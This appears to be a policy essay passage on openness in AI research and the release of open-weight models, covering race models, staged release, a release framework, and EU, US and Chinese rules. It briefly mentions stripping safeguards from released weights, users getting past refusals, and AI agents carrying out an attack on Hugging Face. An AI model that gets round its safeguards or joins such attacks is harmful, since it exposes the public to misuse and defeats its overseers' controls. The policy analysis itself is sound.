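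### Publishing research that criminals can read

In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared they would be used to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and then released them in stages. It called this "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

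Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that both sides of the debate over publishing AI research borrowed too much from software. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders because attackers would probably have found it anyway, programmers can often write a complete fix within weeks, and the fix is easy to distribute. AI research more often helps people exploit social habits. For example, criminals once imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software update can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor ordinary calls and would sometimes flag real people.

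Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a paper but could not have done the research themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because every researcher can say it. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concludes that publishing research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security. It leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as faster science. Its contrast between AI and software also looks weaker now than it did in 2020, because Log4Shell and PHP2Shell showed how slowly software fixes can spread, and some AI research now helps maintainers find flaws that they can repair. The argument remains strong for impersonation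 and biology.

### Bostrom on the short and long term

Open research could make AI less safe in ways other than enabling misuse. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers how openness affects AI developers themselves. He expects openness to be good in the short term because more people can use existing ideas at almost no cost.

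The medium-term effect is less clear. Firms pay for research partly because they can profit from keeping the results to themselves, so a rule requiring every firm to publish might reduce investment. If a single firm chooses to publish more, it probably speeds up progress. It may also benefit, since talented researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them publish.

His main worry is the long term, when developers may be close to building AI far more capable than people. Suppose making such a system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work, but one with a month's lead has to skip it or let a rival overtake. The same problem arises if the safe version runs much more slowly. Shared methods bring competitors closer together, and the more developers there are near the front, the more likely one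 is to go ahead without the precautions.

Bostrom also thinks openness can help, by making it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI and by letting outsiders work on safety. He suggests that outside criticism may improve safety work most, because developers get less objective feedback about safety than about ability and so can fool themselves about safety more easily.

He therefore judges each kind of openness separately. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good, while sharing code and scientific results could make the race closer. Sharing them early does less harm, since most ideas will have spread by the time the dangerous systems arrive. A developer could publish now and stop later, but if it can stop whenever it likes, its openness doesn't credibly commit it to sharing the benefits.

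### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

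Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.0, both know this, and *e* is 1. If the leader takes complete precautions, it scores 0.5. The follower can then win by setting its safety just below 0.5. It would do so because this gives it nearly a 50 per cent chance of success, and it places no value on losing. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own safety to 0.5 and scores 1.0. The follower cannot overtake even with no precautions, so the leader wins, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would cut its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90 per cent.

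For any lead Δ, the follower gets about *s* − Δ by overtaking a leader with safety *s*, and *s*(1 − *e*) by letting it win. It holds back only if the second amount is at least as large, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. A small lead or strong enmity leaves little room for precautions.

The paper's formulas also give the average risk over all possible capabilities. The table applies them to two teams with *e* set to 1. The last column halves the range of capabilities, as sharing methods might do.

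| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds to the risk because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more chances. When teams are less hostile to each other, however, it can be safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own.

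Sharing might also reduce enmity, since a team that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to rush. When everyone's capability is known, the risk depends only on the range of capabilities, µ, divided by the enmity, *e*. If sharing halved both, the risk would stay at 42 per cent. We can't tell from the model which of them sharing would reduce more.

Several of its assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that one team wins and the others stop mattering, whereas AI companies have overtaken each other many times. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some safety work makes a product more useful too. In it, each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team can't respond when a rival takes fewer precautions.

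### What changes when rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change the speed of their AI development at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and the firms risk a shared disaster whenever their AI gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, they can hold each other to a safe pace, in some cases because each knows that the other would respond to cheating by racing.

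Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose safety knowledge advances at 40 per cent of a firm's top speed, and rivals learn of a firm's progress six months late. If the rivals keep to the pace of safety knowledge, a firm that secretly goes at full speed gains a lead worth 3.6 months of top-speed work before they can react. Knowing about rivals' progress therefore makes restraint easier, whereas in the earlier model it usually makes restraint harder. The newer model is probably closer to how AI companies behave, since they can change their plans when a rival does. A company could also let inspectors measure its unreleased models while keeping its training methods secret.

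Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that complete openness would end the race in a model where laboratories compete for a commercial prize and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. With three laboratories, each takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. If they all published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would speed them all up equally. They would then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's invented scenario, which is not a forecast, the last stage of development would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent.

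Gan accepts that real releases fall short of this. Companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Bostrom adds that if everyone has the same algorithms, the developer with the most computing power has the advantage.

Partial openness could be worse than full openness or full secrecy. In Gan's model, laboratories race harder as their number grows. They put 11 per cent of their computing into making AI more capable when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four. If published methods bring more companies close to the front while a few private improvements still decide who wins, each company has more rivals and at least as much reason to race.

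### How quickly methods spread

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published little about how o1 worked, but DeepSeek matched it with R1 within a few months, so secrecy did not protect OpenAI's lead for long.

DeepSeek published its method for R1. Within days of the model's release in January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, using about $30 of computing. Their model was far less capable than R1, but the result shows how quickly people can test a published idea.

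Companies also combine many published ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) listed 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, and DeepSeek had developed only five of them. The share of borrowed ideas may be higher than this, because developers tend to cite their own work. The list could not include secret methods at closed companies. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that the leaders may keep enough improvements private to slow everyone else's progress.

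### Whether openness makes an agreed slowdown harder

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and several rivals voiced support. But any company or country that slows down has to worry about being overtaken, and published research helps its competitors catch up.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a leading country could stop AI development before a rival caught up. In its example, the rival starts six months behind and, according to the model, initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. Once the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up. It would take longer if fewer of the leader's ideas reached it. The result depends heavily on the 81 per cent figure, which nobody has measured.

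If two countries pause AI development, each needs time to respond if the other secretly restarts. In one example, computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a rival that would have needed 12 months if it cheated at the start would need less than six after two years. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Open research makes an agreement harder because it lets more companies and countries get close to the frontier, and the agreement would have to cover and monitor all of them. They could also keep using everything others had published before the pause.

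But companies would find it hard to slow down even if they published nothing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow itself but not the others, and that investors have bet on speed. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing over eleven months.

### The case against secrecy

Companies that keep research private may still race, and outsiders will know less about it. Of 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and a fifth expected public release. One called this "a big risk factor, because there's just less information". Rivals who can't see a company's progress may also overestimate how far ahead it is.

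Secrecy can concentrate power too. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of a few people controlling artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a person). Tan and colleagues argue that open research alone will not prevent this, because a few firms hold most of the computing power and user data. Closed companies can also use published tests and training techniques while keeping their own secret.

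Companies reply that they need trade secrets to profit from expensive research. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that the computer security industry made the same argument for years, and that growing transparency does not seem to have crippled the industry. The comparison is imperfect, since a software vendor can let outsiders examine its encryption and still sell the rest of the product, while a training method may be a large part of an AI company's advantage. But if computing power and user data matter as much as Tan and colleagues say, the leading companies could publish a good deal more and still keep much of their lead.

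## Rules and tests for deciding what to release

A company that regrets publishing its research can keep its next paper private, but it can't take back a model's weights once it has released them. The decision to release weights therefore has to be right the first time, and in most countries the company that trained the model makes that decision alone.

### How companies decide now

Many large developers have written frontier safety policies, a practice that became common after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In these policies, a company promises that if tests show a model has reached a certain level of danger, it will take a stated step, such as giving access only to verified users or not releasing the model. Nearly all the policies cover hacking and weapons of mass destruction. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, nobody knows whether companies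 would keep these promises under pressure. The British and American governments have recognised that restricting a release is one of the strongest safeguards, but neither has a clear procedure for doing it.

Companies rely mostly on their own tests. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons. Release decisions therefore depend on whether a company requires evidence of danger to withhold a model or proof of safety to publish it. The first rule allows publication in doubtful cases, while the second would hardly ever allow a capable model to be published.

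The same paper proposes that testers describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they start. Otherwise a report that a model "gives little help" is hard to interpret, because it could be true for a student with two free weeks but false for five biologists with a year and a laboratory.

### Staged release

A developer can also replace one irreversible decision with several smaller ones, most of which it can reverse. A full sequence might look like this:

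1. Outside specialists test the model on the developer's machines, including versions without safeguards.
2. Selected organisations, such as the maintainers of important software, use it through a hosted service.
3. The public uses the hosted service while the developer watches for misuse.
4. Approved researchers download the weights under an agreement.
5. Anyone can download them.

Casper and colleagues see the main benefit of releasing a model in stages as the chance to notice unexpected uses and change the safeguards or release plan while that is still possible. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety checks.

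The public stage can miss rare misuse. If one user in 100,000 would try a certain kind of attack, a preview with 50,000 users has about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Attackers who know that the weights are coming can also wait for them, since only the hosted version will record what they do. The fourth step can fail too, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed.

So the first two steps probably matter most. Testing with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, measures the capabilities attackers will eventually have, and early access gives defenders time, though the two-week delay for GLM-5.3 gave them very little. A staged release only delays the full release unless some result would stop it, and Tse and colleagues don't name a result that would have kept GLM-5.3's weights private.

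Developers can publish filters along with the weights at the last step. Users can easily disable them, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes them as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a starting point for companies that build products on the model.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a more detailed framework for deciding when full release is acceptable. It covers only models near the frontier, and it deals with misuse and accidents. They left out the danger that a model escapes human control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse.

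They ask reviewers to consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what rules people will run the model, and whether anyone can watch or stop them.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. For deliberate misuse, the framework distinguishes ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like the developer's own.
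- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible, especially any step that would otherwise have stopped the attacker.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together outpace the fourth. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year can therefore be acceptable the next if defences have improved.

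Tse and colleagues want stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A hosted model's developer can keep some attackers out, whereas every kind of attacker can get published weights at once, along with any copies that others have stripped of safeguards. Reviewers therefore have to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do with further training. Tse and colleagues admit that the difference is less clear in practice, since hosted models' safeguards can fail too. They also say that thresholds for open models could loosen over time if outsiders' safety work proves effective.

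Suppose a model is good at breaking into office software. Its developer tests it on 100 practice attacks, first with its safeguards on and again after removing them and training the model further.

| | Hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | One company's computers, with records of use | Any computer in any country, with no records |
| Threat source | Users who get past the refusals before the company notices | All four kinds of attacker, who can share altered copies |
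| Enabling capability | Completes 4 of 100 attacks | Completes 35 of 100 attacks |
| Societal resilience | Most offices install fixes within weeks, but hospitals take a year | The same |

Suppose the company has decided that 20 successful attacks should trigger extra precautions. The hosted version is well below that level and the open-weight version is above it, although they started as the same file. The lack of monitoring is a reason to set the trigger for open weights lower still, perhaps at 10. (A reviewer who has already tested the altered model shouldn't lower the trigger again because people can alter it, since that would count the same danger twice.)

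The framework sorts models into three zones. Green means the company can publish the weights, because even altered copies pose an acceptable risk. Red means the company suspends the release. The invented model would probably fall in the yellow zone between them, where the company can host the model, give access to approved users or release it in stages. The company might give hospitals' software suppliers nine months of hosted access and then test again. If most hospitals have installed the fixes by then, the model could move to green without any change to its weights.

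The framework also accounts for the possibility that another company might publish an equally capable model in the meantime, because it calls for fewer precautions when the marginal risk is low. But Tse and colleagues share the worry that small increases in risk add up, and tell developers to review the whole trend periodically. They don't say how to decide when these two considerations conflict.

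That is typical of the framework, which relies on an overall judgement and has no formula. Two honest reviewers could put my invented model in different zones, and a company that wants to publish can emphasise whichever facts favour publishing. The judgement would be more convincing if someone other than the developer made it. The framework calls for independent audits with full access to the weights, especially for models that surpass the best closed ones, but a company that ignores the framework faces no penalty.

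### Duties for whoever runs the model

Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance is for organisations that have already decided to use an open-weight model. Scovetta (2026) announced it on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The supplier of a closed model often provides guardrails and security monitoring, but an open-weight model often comes only as files, so the organisation that runs it has to provide these protections itself.

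Help Net Security reports that the guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias. Companies are supposed to work out which risks matter for their own use. A firm that sorts invoices with a model on an isolated machine has little reason to fear that strangers will trick the model, but it should care a lot about errors. A bank whose customers type questions into the same model has to worry about both.

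On 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training tools built on the same list of risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has also used the list in a public safety index that covers open and closed models. The index tests models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a model can't get a good score by refusing everything.

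This is sensible advice for organisations that want to prevent harm, and free tests could help those that can't afford to write their own. The advice does nothing to stop people who download a model to cause harm. Microsoft, like NVIDIA, gains when more businesses run open-weight models, because it rents out the computers. It therefore suits both companies to treat safety as the customer's job.

### European law

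The EU's AI Act exempts some developers of open models from some of its duties. Since August 2025, the developer of a new general-purpose model has had to document it for regulators and for firms that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights and basic technical information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to provide the documentation but must still meet the other two requirements. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users, so Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 would not qualify.

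The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them against intruders. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and ask for a model's withdrawal or recall. Withdrawing an open-weight model can stop new downloads from the official source but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

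Someone who modifies a model can take on the developer's duties if the change is large enough. Under the guidelines, the main sign of such a change is that it used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so the rule will rarely apply to people who do it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates software while avoiding putting the burden on volunteers like Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils. A company that sells products containing open-source components has to check those components, report flaws to their maintainers and share any fix it writes. An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use, as some foundations do, counts as a "steward". Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, where they are involved in development, report flaws that attackers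 are using, but they don't face fines. Under the law as adopted in 2024, manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

This division makes sense for software because the companies that profit from a component can repair it. A company that finds a fault in an open-weight model can report it, but often can't write a fix that the developer could simply adopt.

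### The United States and China

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, studied whether to restrict powerful open-weight models. It concluded that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights", as quoted by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, and recommended monitoring the models instead. It suggested using the abilities of the best closed models as one warning sign, since open models were likely to match them within months or years.

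President Trump revoked the order behind that study in January 2025, but his administration's AI plan that July also encouraged open-weight models. A year later, Chinese models had become successful, and PPC Land reports that parts of the administration were considering restrictions on them. Such restrictions would depend on who made a model, so they would not stop an American company from publishing an equally dangerous one.

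In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses two bills that members of Congress proposed in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act would turn state rules on safety plans and incident reports into federal ones and create an emergency power to shut models down, though he had not yet read that bill closely. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to be able to cut off a hosted model in a crisis, with fines of around $20 million a day. It would exempt open-weight models, because nobody could comply in their case. Mowshowitz calls this special treatment for models that are "inherently unsafe in this way". He also argues that no law can both allow every open release, however dangerous, and prevent a catastrophe caused by one.

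Tse and colleagues describe a safety framework from a Chinese national standards committee on cybersecurity. The committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and list forbidden uses. The framework is guidance, and developers still decide whether to publish a model.

### The July 2026 letter and the replies

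The companies' letter against a ban on open-weight models came out on 24 July 2026. It had 25 signatories at launch, according to NVIDIA's version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's version (2026). OpenAI joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Just days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. A company can consistently oppose a ban and give that warning if it only worries about the most capable models, but the letter doesn't distinguish those models from others.

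The signatories' economic argument is fairly strong. Universities and small firms can build on a model they could never afford to train, customers don't get locked into one supplier, and competition lowers prices. On safety, besides their argument about defenders, they say that closed models can also fail or be hacked, and that more people can find and fix flaws in open ones. They acknowledge that nobody can recall published weights, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". I don't see how this would work for the worst cases, since the model would already be public by the time the harm was demonstrated.

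Anthropic replied on 27 July in a post by Dario Amodei. He wrote that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop criminals. He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping companies from training on closed models' answers to copy them on an industrial scale, and requiring safety tests for all models, open or closed, except less capable ones. The tests would have to be worldwide, and he thinks China might agree to some because it also has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons.

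Anthropic has a commercial stake in this. The Next Web reports that the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model in this way to build Kimi K3, and that the Treasury secretary suggested sanctions. That makes the proposal about copying look self-interested, though testing would burden Anthropic too. The harder question is whether to test models with their safeguards on. If testers leave them on, an open-weight model may pass and then become dangerous as soon as someone removes them. If testers remove the safeguards from open-weight models, an open model and a closed one with identical abilities could get different verdicts, and above some level of ability the rule would in effect ban open release.

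Amodei says that testing should settle whether open models pose more risk. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, said that they carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation answered that people can fix the flaws they can see. His argument is a good one for software but much weaker for a model whose flaws outsiders can find more easily than they can repair.

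Mozilla signed the letter. Krikorian argues that a closed company can cut off access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. This is partly wrong, since Anthropic has banned accounts for work that could have supported biological weapons. His stronger point is that most of the companies with the strongest open-weight models are outside Washington's reach, so an American rule would mainly restrict American developers. That supports an international agreement, if governments can reach one, as much as it supports having no rule.

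The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers regulation the greater danger. It argues that restrictions would hold back American developers, and that if only a few closed models remained, a government could more easily interfere with people's access to information. It does not discuss the permanence of a release. It also names Claude as the attacker in the Hugging Face attack, but the agents were OpenAI's.

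### Limits only for the most capable models

Many safety researchers want to restrict only a few models. Özcan and colleagues value open-weight models for their benefits to startups, teachers and independent researchers, but worry that one serious misuse could turn the public against all such models. They want stronger safeguards, better-prepared societies and clear thresholds for open release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed, and argues that current rules are not equipped to handle models that can't be recalled after release.

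A release limit that applied only to the most capable models would affect very few people, because most of the two million models on Hugging Face are nowhere near dangerous. It would also preserve most of the benefits of open release. A hospital, for example, doesn't need a model with the strongest hacking abilities to summarise letters.

The limit is hard to keep in the right place. If it applies only to the best models at the time, a model restricted one year can be released the next, even if its abilities are just as dangerous. If it applies to a fixed level of ability, more models reach it every year, and a rule meant for three companies eventually covers fifty. A fixed level tracks the danger more closely, but it needs some way to lift the restriction on a model when defences catch up. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework allows for this in principle by considering societal resilience.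 For hacking, regulators could check whether system owners have installed the fixes, but for biology they would need evidence that vaccines, screening of DNA orders and hospitals could cope, which is much harder to get.
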